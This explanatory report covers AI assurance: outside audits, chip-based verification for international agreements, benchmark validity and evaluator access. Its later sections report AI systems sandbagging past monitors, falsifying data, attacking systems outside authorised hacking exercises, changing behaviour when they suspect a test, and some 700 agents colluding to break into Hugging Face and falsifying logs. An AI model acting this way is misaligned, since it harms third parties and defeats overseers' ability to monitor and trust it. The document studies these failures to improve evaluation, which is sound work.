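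Outsiders seldom get the full record of a system's decisions unless the organisation that uses it helps them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, cooperated throughout a fairness audit. Outsiders also cannot make anyone act on what they find. Kalkar and colleagues cite *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) for the point that independent evaluations cannot deliver accountability without support from other institutions.

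### The case for putting frontier models first

Some of the most serious risks arise before anyone deploys a model. A thief could steal the model from the developer's servers. A model can also attack outside systems during testing, as happened several times in 2026. Assessors cannot examine these risks at a council or hospital, because none is using the model yet.

Testing the model also saves effort, because a defect in it can reach every product built on it. When American government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for instance, OpenAI could fix them for every user at once. Evaluators going from one deployer to the next might have found the same flaws repeatedly, but more likely they would have missed them, since few deployers employ people who know how to attack software.

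The worst outcomes are also harder to undo. Michigan could repay the people it had wrongly accused, even if it took a decade, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. These are good reasons for testing frontier models thoroughly, but not for testing only those models. Michigan's $20 million settlement was 2% of the Illinois act's $1 billion damage threshold, so a scheme limited to catastrophes would not have covered MiDAS.

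### Where the two views fit together and where they compete

In principle, the two kinds of assessment support each other, and Kalkar and colleagues describe testing in context as a complement to testing models. In their example of a tutoring program built on a frontier model, the evaluator would need expertise in both AI and education. Model tests could show whether the tutor can be tricked into giving dangerous advice, and classroom tests could show whether pupils learn anything from it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some tools for combining such evidence, including a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life and a rubric covering both how an organisation built and deployed a system and how well it works.

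Testing in context competes with frontier testing mainly for money. If the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year were divided among the roughly 150 English councils responsible for special-needs education, each would get about £440,000, enough for a handful of staff. Nobody would then be left to test whether new models help with biological weapons. Some advocates of testing in context stand to gain from it, as do many advocates of frontier audits. Kalkar and colleagues' paper has four authors, two of whom organise FRAME, an initiative for testing AI in real-world conditions.

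The two sides compete less directly for people. Both want the few experts who can design a sound test. But a specialist in biological weapons would be little use in a special-needs department, where an experienced caseworker could spot errors that a machine-learning researcher would miss. Some of the most valuable checks at the point of use need hardly any knowledge of AI. In Michigan, reading a few dozen files and telephoning the claimants would have been enough.

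## The view that states must be able to check one another

A government can order the companies on its territory to accept auditors, but it cannot send auditors into another country's data centres. If the United States or China wanted to limit the development of dangerous AI, it would worry that the other was continuing in secret. Some researchers therefore want treaty-grade verification, meaning checks strong enough to work between rival states that do not trust each other and will not share their secrets. This is far more demanding than current audits of companies, in which the auditor accepts a good deal without checking it.

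### Who wants it, and for what kind of agreement

Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Both sides might prefer mutual restraint, but neither will hold back if it can't see what the other is doing. Their precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. New ways of checking missiles had helped make that treaty possible.

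The idea gained support inside the industry in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

People who want verification tools disagree about what to use them for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances altogether. The think tank IFP only wants governments to be ready to limit the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. It argues that better verification would make narrow limits possible. Without it, governments might have to resort to mass inspections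 or shut down data centres, which would halt research they had meant only to slow.

American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how to turn safety goals into claims that each country could check. The two governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but that neither side explained how this would work.

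### Why inspectors would look at computing power

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms fit on a drive and can be carried out of a building. For computing power, a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Harack and colleagues argue that computing power is therefore the easiest of the three to control, through the chips. Electricity would be a poor point of control because it has so many other uses.

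*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for calculating how much computation a customer of a cloud provider has used:

Computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a treaty required states to declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, also the number in the Illinois act. A developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation, which means they achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice.

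- Speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second
- Time to reach the threshold: 10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 289 days

With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days. An inspector therefore needs to know both the number of chips and how long they have been running to tell whether the developer has crossed the threshold. The export proposal would have cloud providers report each customer's use twice a year. That is frequent enough to catch the 289-day run in progress, but the 29-day run could start and finish between two reports.

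The inference gets weaker if the developer spreads the work across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could finish the run in the same 289 days, if the longer connections between them did not slow the training. Each site would perform only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the inspector would have to find all ten and work out that they were training the same model. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will become practical with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones.

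If a new training method needs a quarter of the computation, the developer can produce an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in 72 days, without breaking the rule. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more harmless projects. Some models also now gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

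A limit on computation can delay access to a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it permanently. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Six layers of verification

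Baker and colleagues propose that states declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters were hidden. A cheater will violate whichever of these conditions is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a sensible cheater would hide a cluster, so the effective detection rate would be 30%.

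Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four points.

The most detailed evidence would come from **security features inside the chips**. These could produce a signed record of the code and data used to train a model, which would expose a developer's false account of the training. Some chips already have suitable features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break today's versions, and the attacker might be the state that owns the chips. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that confidential computing features do not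 yet work across several AI chips at once, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

**Network taps** are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. Software compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced, which could reveal that a cluster was doing something else. Both sides could inspect the devices beforehand, and neither would have to trust the AI chips. The most thorough version requires manufacturers to redesign some of their networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler design that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. This would make the results of secret work harder to smuggle out, though it would not directly prevent the work itself.

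**Analogue sensors** measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would rerun random samples of the declared work on chips they trust, estimate how much power all the declared work should have used, and check whether the sensors recorded more, which might indicate undeclared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit hidden work only weakly, but that additional checks could reduce the amount that might go undetected to about 6% of a machine's declared capacity. A November trial, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a recent AI chip.

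Sensors and taps are no use in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To help find such sites, Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. A chip could also help to prove its location by replying to a signed message from a server. If the reply comes back over optical fibre within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, because light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. This works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another device.

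The layers that rely on people need much less new technology. Whistleblower programmes would let staff see some of their employer's declarations and confidentially report false ones. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a state to silence staff. There are many potential informants; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

Interviews could catch violations that nobody volunteers to report. Inspectors would question employees separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Better lie detectors would make this more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

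National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, using spies, intercepted communications and hacking. This makes them especially useful for finding hidden data centres. But their evidence is hard to share, so smaller countries may have to take an American or Chinese accusation on trust.

Any of the human layers could be set up fairly soon, but it is unclear how reliable they would be. A state could confine a secret project to a small group of people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. The group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

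Combining layers helps because they have different weaknesses. If three checks each miss a violation half the time, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. The human layers also protect the technical ones, since tampering with thousands of chips takes engineers, and one of them might report it. But failures will not always be independent, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. More layers also mean more false alarms, so an agreement would need a procedure for ambiguous findings. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation and then temporarily shutting down the cluster.

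### What nuclear inspectors count

Baker and colleagues borrowed part of their scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with the operator's records. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras that show signs of tampering. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors under American and Soviet arms treaties counted missiles and launchers.

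Few companies can make chips, and inspectors can count them, so they resemble plutonium in some ways. Computation is much harder to count than either. Someone can copy a trained model without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it would if they took plutonium from a store. A finished computation may also leave only logs, which the operator can alter, and none of the physical traces that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces where uranium has been enriched. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

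The same chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A big training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo but as versatile as a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The fermenter's versatility is one reason the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspectorate.

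*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues, more optimistically, that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and a partial inspection system that states could expand quickly once they had the political will.

### Whether rivals would accept the checks

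In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific findings.

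Daley expects the same trouble with AI. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which will make the fear of spying worse. Better technology does not necessarily help, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also reveal how fast a country could expand its computing power or where its military work takes place.

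One way to protect secrets is to build systems that release only a conclusion, such as whether a run stayed below the limit. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. Daley also wants such filters but doubts that they can block every leak. Even a series of yes-or-no answers might reveal a laboratory's schedule when someone combines it with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Daley considers it unproven that filtering would hold up against a hostile state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

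The countries may also not want a deal. A leading country that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to slow down or to warn its rival. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Verification cannot remove either objection, because it can only make agreements possible when both sides would want them if they could rely on each other.

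Some of the tools could do harm even if they worked. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would block any computation that broke the rules. Whoever controlled the approvals could disable the computers of a rival or a domestic opponent. Requiring several parties to agree to any shutdown, or limiting the system to very large clusters, would reduce that danger. An agreement could also avoid it by using equipment that reports on chips but cannot switch them off.

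### How much time and money it would take

Harack and colleagues judged which agreements states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
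| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to pace AI development belongs in the fifth row. Its change from "no" to "yes" depends on the effort, and so far there has been little. Tom Milton, who runs the British engineering company Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verification for international agreements, under a quarter of what the AI Security Institute spends in a year. Amodo builds verification equipment, so Milton has an interest in describing the field as neglected, but IFP also considers the technology immature.

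Verification research needs expensive hardware. According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP proposes that the US government and the industry form a consortium to provide this hardware, run contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. Installing verification devices everywhere would be a much larger job, since the most precise version of the off-chip checks might need one for every AI chip, millions in all.

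Some trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing equipment on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests matter more than further designs because almost nobody has yet attacked the existing designs with the resources of a state.

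This research costs little compared with a single frontier data centre, so it seems worth funding even if an agreement is unlikely. Time is the greater constraint. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the later ban on all nuclear tests. If the United States and China reached a deal on AI in the next year or two, they would have to rely mostly on informants, interviews and their own spies.

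## Do the tests measure what they are said to measure?

How much anyone can conclude from testing an AI system, whether for its developer, a government or a treaty, depends on validity, reliability and elicitation. A test is valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure, and reliable if repeating it would give much the same result. A driving test in an empty car park might be reliable, since the same people would pass every time, but it would not be a valid test of driving in traffic. Elicitation means drawing out everything the system can do, and without it a capable system can look weak.

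### How a benchmark wore out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for software engineering, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and then automated tests that it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers then routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models.

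Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised them to stop. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that one of its older models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these had hidden tests that demanded details the description never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

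Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the problems and the human-written fixes are public. OpenAI checked one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the software's later release notes.

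Flawed tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97%. If that run used all 500 problems unchanged, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have been very good at guessing what the tests required, or it may have remembered the answers, and we can't tell which from the score.

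The leaderboard's ranking of the top models is also unreliable. The second model scored 96.4%, solving three fewer of the 500 problems than the leader, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. With this many problems and scores this high, chance alone can easily move a result by 1.5 points in either direction.

AI-written code can legitimately pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough for an employer to use. METR (2026) paid four people who maintain three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests, and they would have rejected many of them.

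Most benchmarks have had less expert scrutiny than SWE-bench Verified. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure things like reasoning or safety but lacked a clear, agreed definition of them, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. A regulator who wanted to write an existing benchmark into a rule would have few sound ones to choose from.

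New, unpublished problems would be harder to learn in advance. OpenAI favours privately written benchmarks for this reason, but they are expensive, and outsiders can't read the questions to check them for flaws.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the software and computing allowances it used to run SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly when the group retested key models. The models were the same, so the earlier scores had partly measured Epoch's setup. If a test of dangerous capabilities has the same weakness, a model may look safe because its testers gave it poor tools.

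Safeguards can hide an ability too. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses gets a low score on a virology test whether or not it knows the answers. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with some safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of the same OpenAI model before its release in November. One had no biological safeguards, so SecureBio could measure what the model knew. Another lacked only the classifiers that check conversations. It was supposed to refuse dangerous requests on its own, but it rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every time.

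The version with full safeguards had refused all these requests from the start. An evaluator who tested only that version would have recorded a perfect result and missed that one of the two layers of protection was barely working.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when OpenAI told it to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. Testers therefore cannot rely on those monitors to rule out sandbagging, although the result doesn't show that the model would do it without being told to.

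### What a clean result permits one to conclude

If an auditor tries 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeeds, that does not prove the safeguard works, because the result could be due to chance.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual method is to find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

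(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
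| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. If a fault is tolerable only once in a million uses, an auditor would need three million clean trials, which is usually too many for people to write or grade.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If the auditor's 300 trials are 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks, and the rewording makes no difference to the result, the auditor has in effect run only ten trials. The upper bound is then about 26% instead of 1%.

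The second assumption is harder to meet. For OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. In 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model never falsified any. By the rule of three, the failure rate should be at most 0.015%. But in 10,000 otherwise identical runs without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is 11 times the supposed maximum. An evaluator who had run only the first version would have had a tight limit on the failure rate, but only for a situation that most users might never create.

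Britain's AISI found a bigger effect from a change of wording. It gave the same model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. At the lower rate, another set of 500 runs would have about a one in seven chance of finding no such attacks, so a different team could accurately have reported none.

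In its own test of almost the same question, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, a honeypot, in a system they were not supposed to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cited the 0% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, to support calling the model its most aligned. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the cautions in the system card, which now warns that a zero in this test does not show that the model would respect every limit in the real world.

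AISI's 12% result shows why the card is right. Both exercises tested whether a model stays within its authorised limits during a hard hacking task, but one found no attacks and the other found dozens. OpenAI's result is good evidence that the new model behaves better than the old one in that kind of honeypot, but poor evidence that it stays within its limits in general, which is what a regulator would want to know.

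### Models that recognise a test

Tests also differ from real use if a model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown evaluation awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. A year later, Apollo found it in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The tests were different, so these figures do not give a rate of growth. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

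A model's awareness that it is being tested does not distort the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment suggesting that evaluators can no longer safely assume this. The experiment used a task in which models often cheat, and added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, it covered only one change to the instructions, but evaluators with the budget for extra runs could add the same line to their own tests. A small difference would not be completely reassuring, because the model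 might have suspected a test even without the line.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. If it recognises half of the 300 clean trials, only 150 still count, and the upper bound doubles to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no upper bound. Evaluators can't make this correction precisely, because they usually detect awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it there, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had.

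Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the hacking exercise was a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it correctly concluded they were fake, the 12% would overstate the danger. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems.

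One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. It studied this method with about 1.3 million conversations across several versions of GPT-5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts made this way with what happened after release. When the rate of a bad behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was right about the direction 92% of the time.

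Replaying past conversations works less well for agents, which use tools, because another model has to invent the tools' responses. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. The method also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the conversations, because they are private.

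### Whether the law should wait for better tests

One conclusion is that it is too early to make tests compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues warn that support for independent verification is growing faster than the work of designing it. A certificate from a poor test may make a company's customers less careful than they would be without one. Legal requirements also tend to stay in force after the tests they name have stopped being useful. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away. If a law named today's best benchmark for those audits, the benchmark would probably be outdated by the time they began.

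The opposite conclusion is that good tests will come only if somebody has to pay for them. American drug law is an encouraging precedent. From 1962, manufacturers had to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and detailed rules in 1970 set out what counted as well controlled. The requirement created a steady demand for trials, statisticians and better methods. AI companies have much less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass them when testing is voluntary.

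The precedent fits AI only in part. Researchers had run a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis treatment, in the 1940s, so the 1962 law spread a method that already existed. Nobody yet has an equally trusted method for testing a system that may detect that it is being tested. Funding and access to models' internal workings could help researchers find one, but a legal deadline can't guarantee that they will.

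How valid a test needs to be depends on how the law uses the result. It already seems justified to require developers to test, publish their methods and state the remaining uncertainty, because even an imperfect test can find faults, as SecureBio's did. Such a law could name the property to test and leave the choice of benchmark to rules that officials can update quickly. Treating a pass as proof of safety, or as a defence in court, would require much better evidence of validity than anyone has now.

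The most useful evidence would come from comparing findings before release with incidents afterwards. Evaluators would record their predictions for many models from several developers, and someone else would count the incidents. OpenAI's forecasts are a start, but they cover only one company's models and fairly common faults. Serious incidents are rarer, so the study would be slow. Suppose serious incidents followed 30% of the releases in which testers had found a problem and 10% of the others. Researchers would need about 60 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If six developers each released a model every two months, and testers found problems in half of them, collecting that many would take more than three years.

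A good test can also distort the comparison between test results and later incidents. SecureBio reported a fault and OpenAI fixed it before release, so it could not cause an incident. In a simple count, the report would look like a false alarm. To separate the faults that developers fixed from those they left alone, researchers would need to know what happened inside the company between the test and the launch.

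## How much must an outside evaluator see, and what may it publish?

An outsider has to read a company's records or talk to its staff to find out what happened there between a test and a launch. Until 2026, almost no outsiders could do either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations of frontier models had consisted of testing a version of the model through a programming interface, which is enough to check only some claims.

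### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it helps to check | What the evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons | A weak safeguard behind a strong one |
| Special versions of the model, such as one without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | An ability the model conceals |
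| The model's internal workings | The model isn't concealing an ability or behaving well only because it recognises a test | What in its training made it behave as it does |
| Training records, and versions of the model saved during training | The company did not reward the model for deception | What the company's staff let the model do afterwards |
| Monitoring systems and logs | The company watches what its own AI agents do | Activity that never reached the logs |
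| Staff and internal documents | The safety team can delay a release | Problems that nobody noticed or dares to mention |

Full access of one kind doesn't make up for lacking another. An evaluator who can read every number inside a model can't tell from them whether anyone responds to the alarms the model sets off, and interviewing the whole safety team won't show whether the model recognises tests.

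The classic argument against relying on queries is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs will make it misbehave. With access to its internal workings, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push it towards a harmful answer, or briefly retrain it to see whether a missing ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Their evidence came mostly from academic research, because few auditors had had this kind of access to a leading model.

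More direct evidence came in October 2025, when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR had read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could see the material withheld from the public. But it still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith.

In March 2026, METR went further and sent one person to work inside Anthropic for three weeks. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning the evaluator had nearly the same access as staff. The evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In one case, changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make the monitors much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR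 called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

No number of questions to the public chatbot would have exposed that flaw. The pilot doesn't show how much of the success came from the evaluator's access and how much from their skill, because nobody asked an equally skilled person to try with less access.

Records from training can also reveal behaviour that is hard to interpret in the finished model. During one stretch of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone who tested only the final version would have seen only the end of this rise and could not have investigated its cause. Some models never reach a final version. Apollo Research makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests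 just before release could not have caught the most serious incident of the summer.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

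The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. After the team noted in its second draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. This gave the team about 1,300 transcripts in total, and it also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

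The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also concluded that the agents acted mainly to learn how their test would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

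It is hard to say exactly what the outside evaluators added to OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day, acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR had not seen that report in advance and did not try to confirm it.

The investigators added a check on whether OpenAI had handed over enough. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider can use the same method whenever a company claims to have supplied all its records, provided there are two sets of records that should match.

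They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases they saw were small and easy to spot. Even so, an auditor of AI agents now has to consider that the agents, not only the company, may have altered the evidence.

There was a lot that the team could not establish:

- It could not question or run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
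- It could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, only ask for it, and it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.
- It could not read most of the material itself. It delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that they had misled it.
- Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

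A regulator would probably care most about the questions in the last group. On those, the public still has mainly OpenAI's word.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR said at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

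METR also admitted that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Better redaction terms alone would not remove this pressure, which exists whenever a company can decline to invite the evaluator back.

### What the companies pledged and what they agreed

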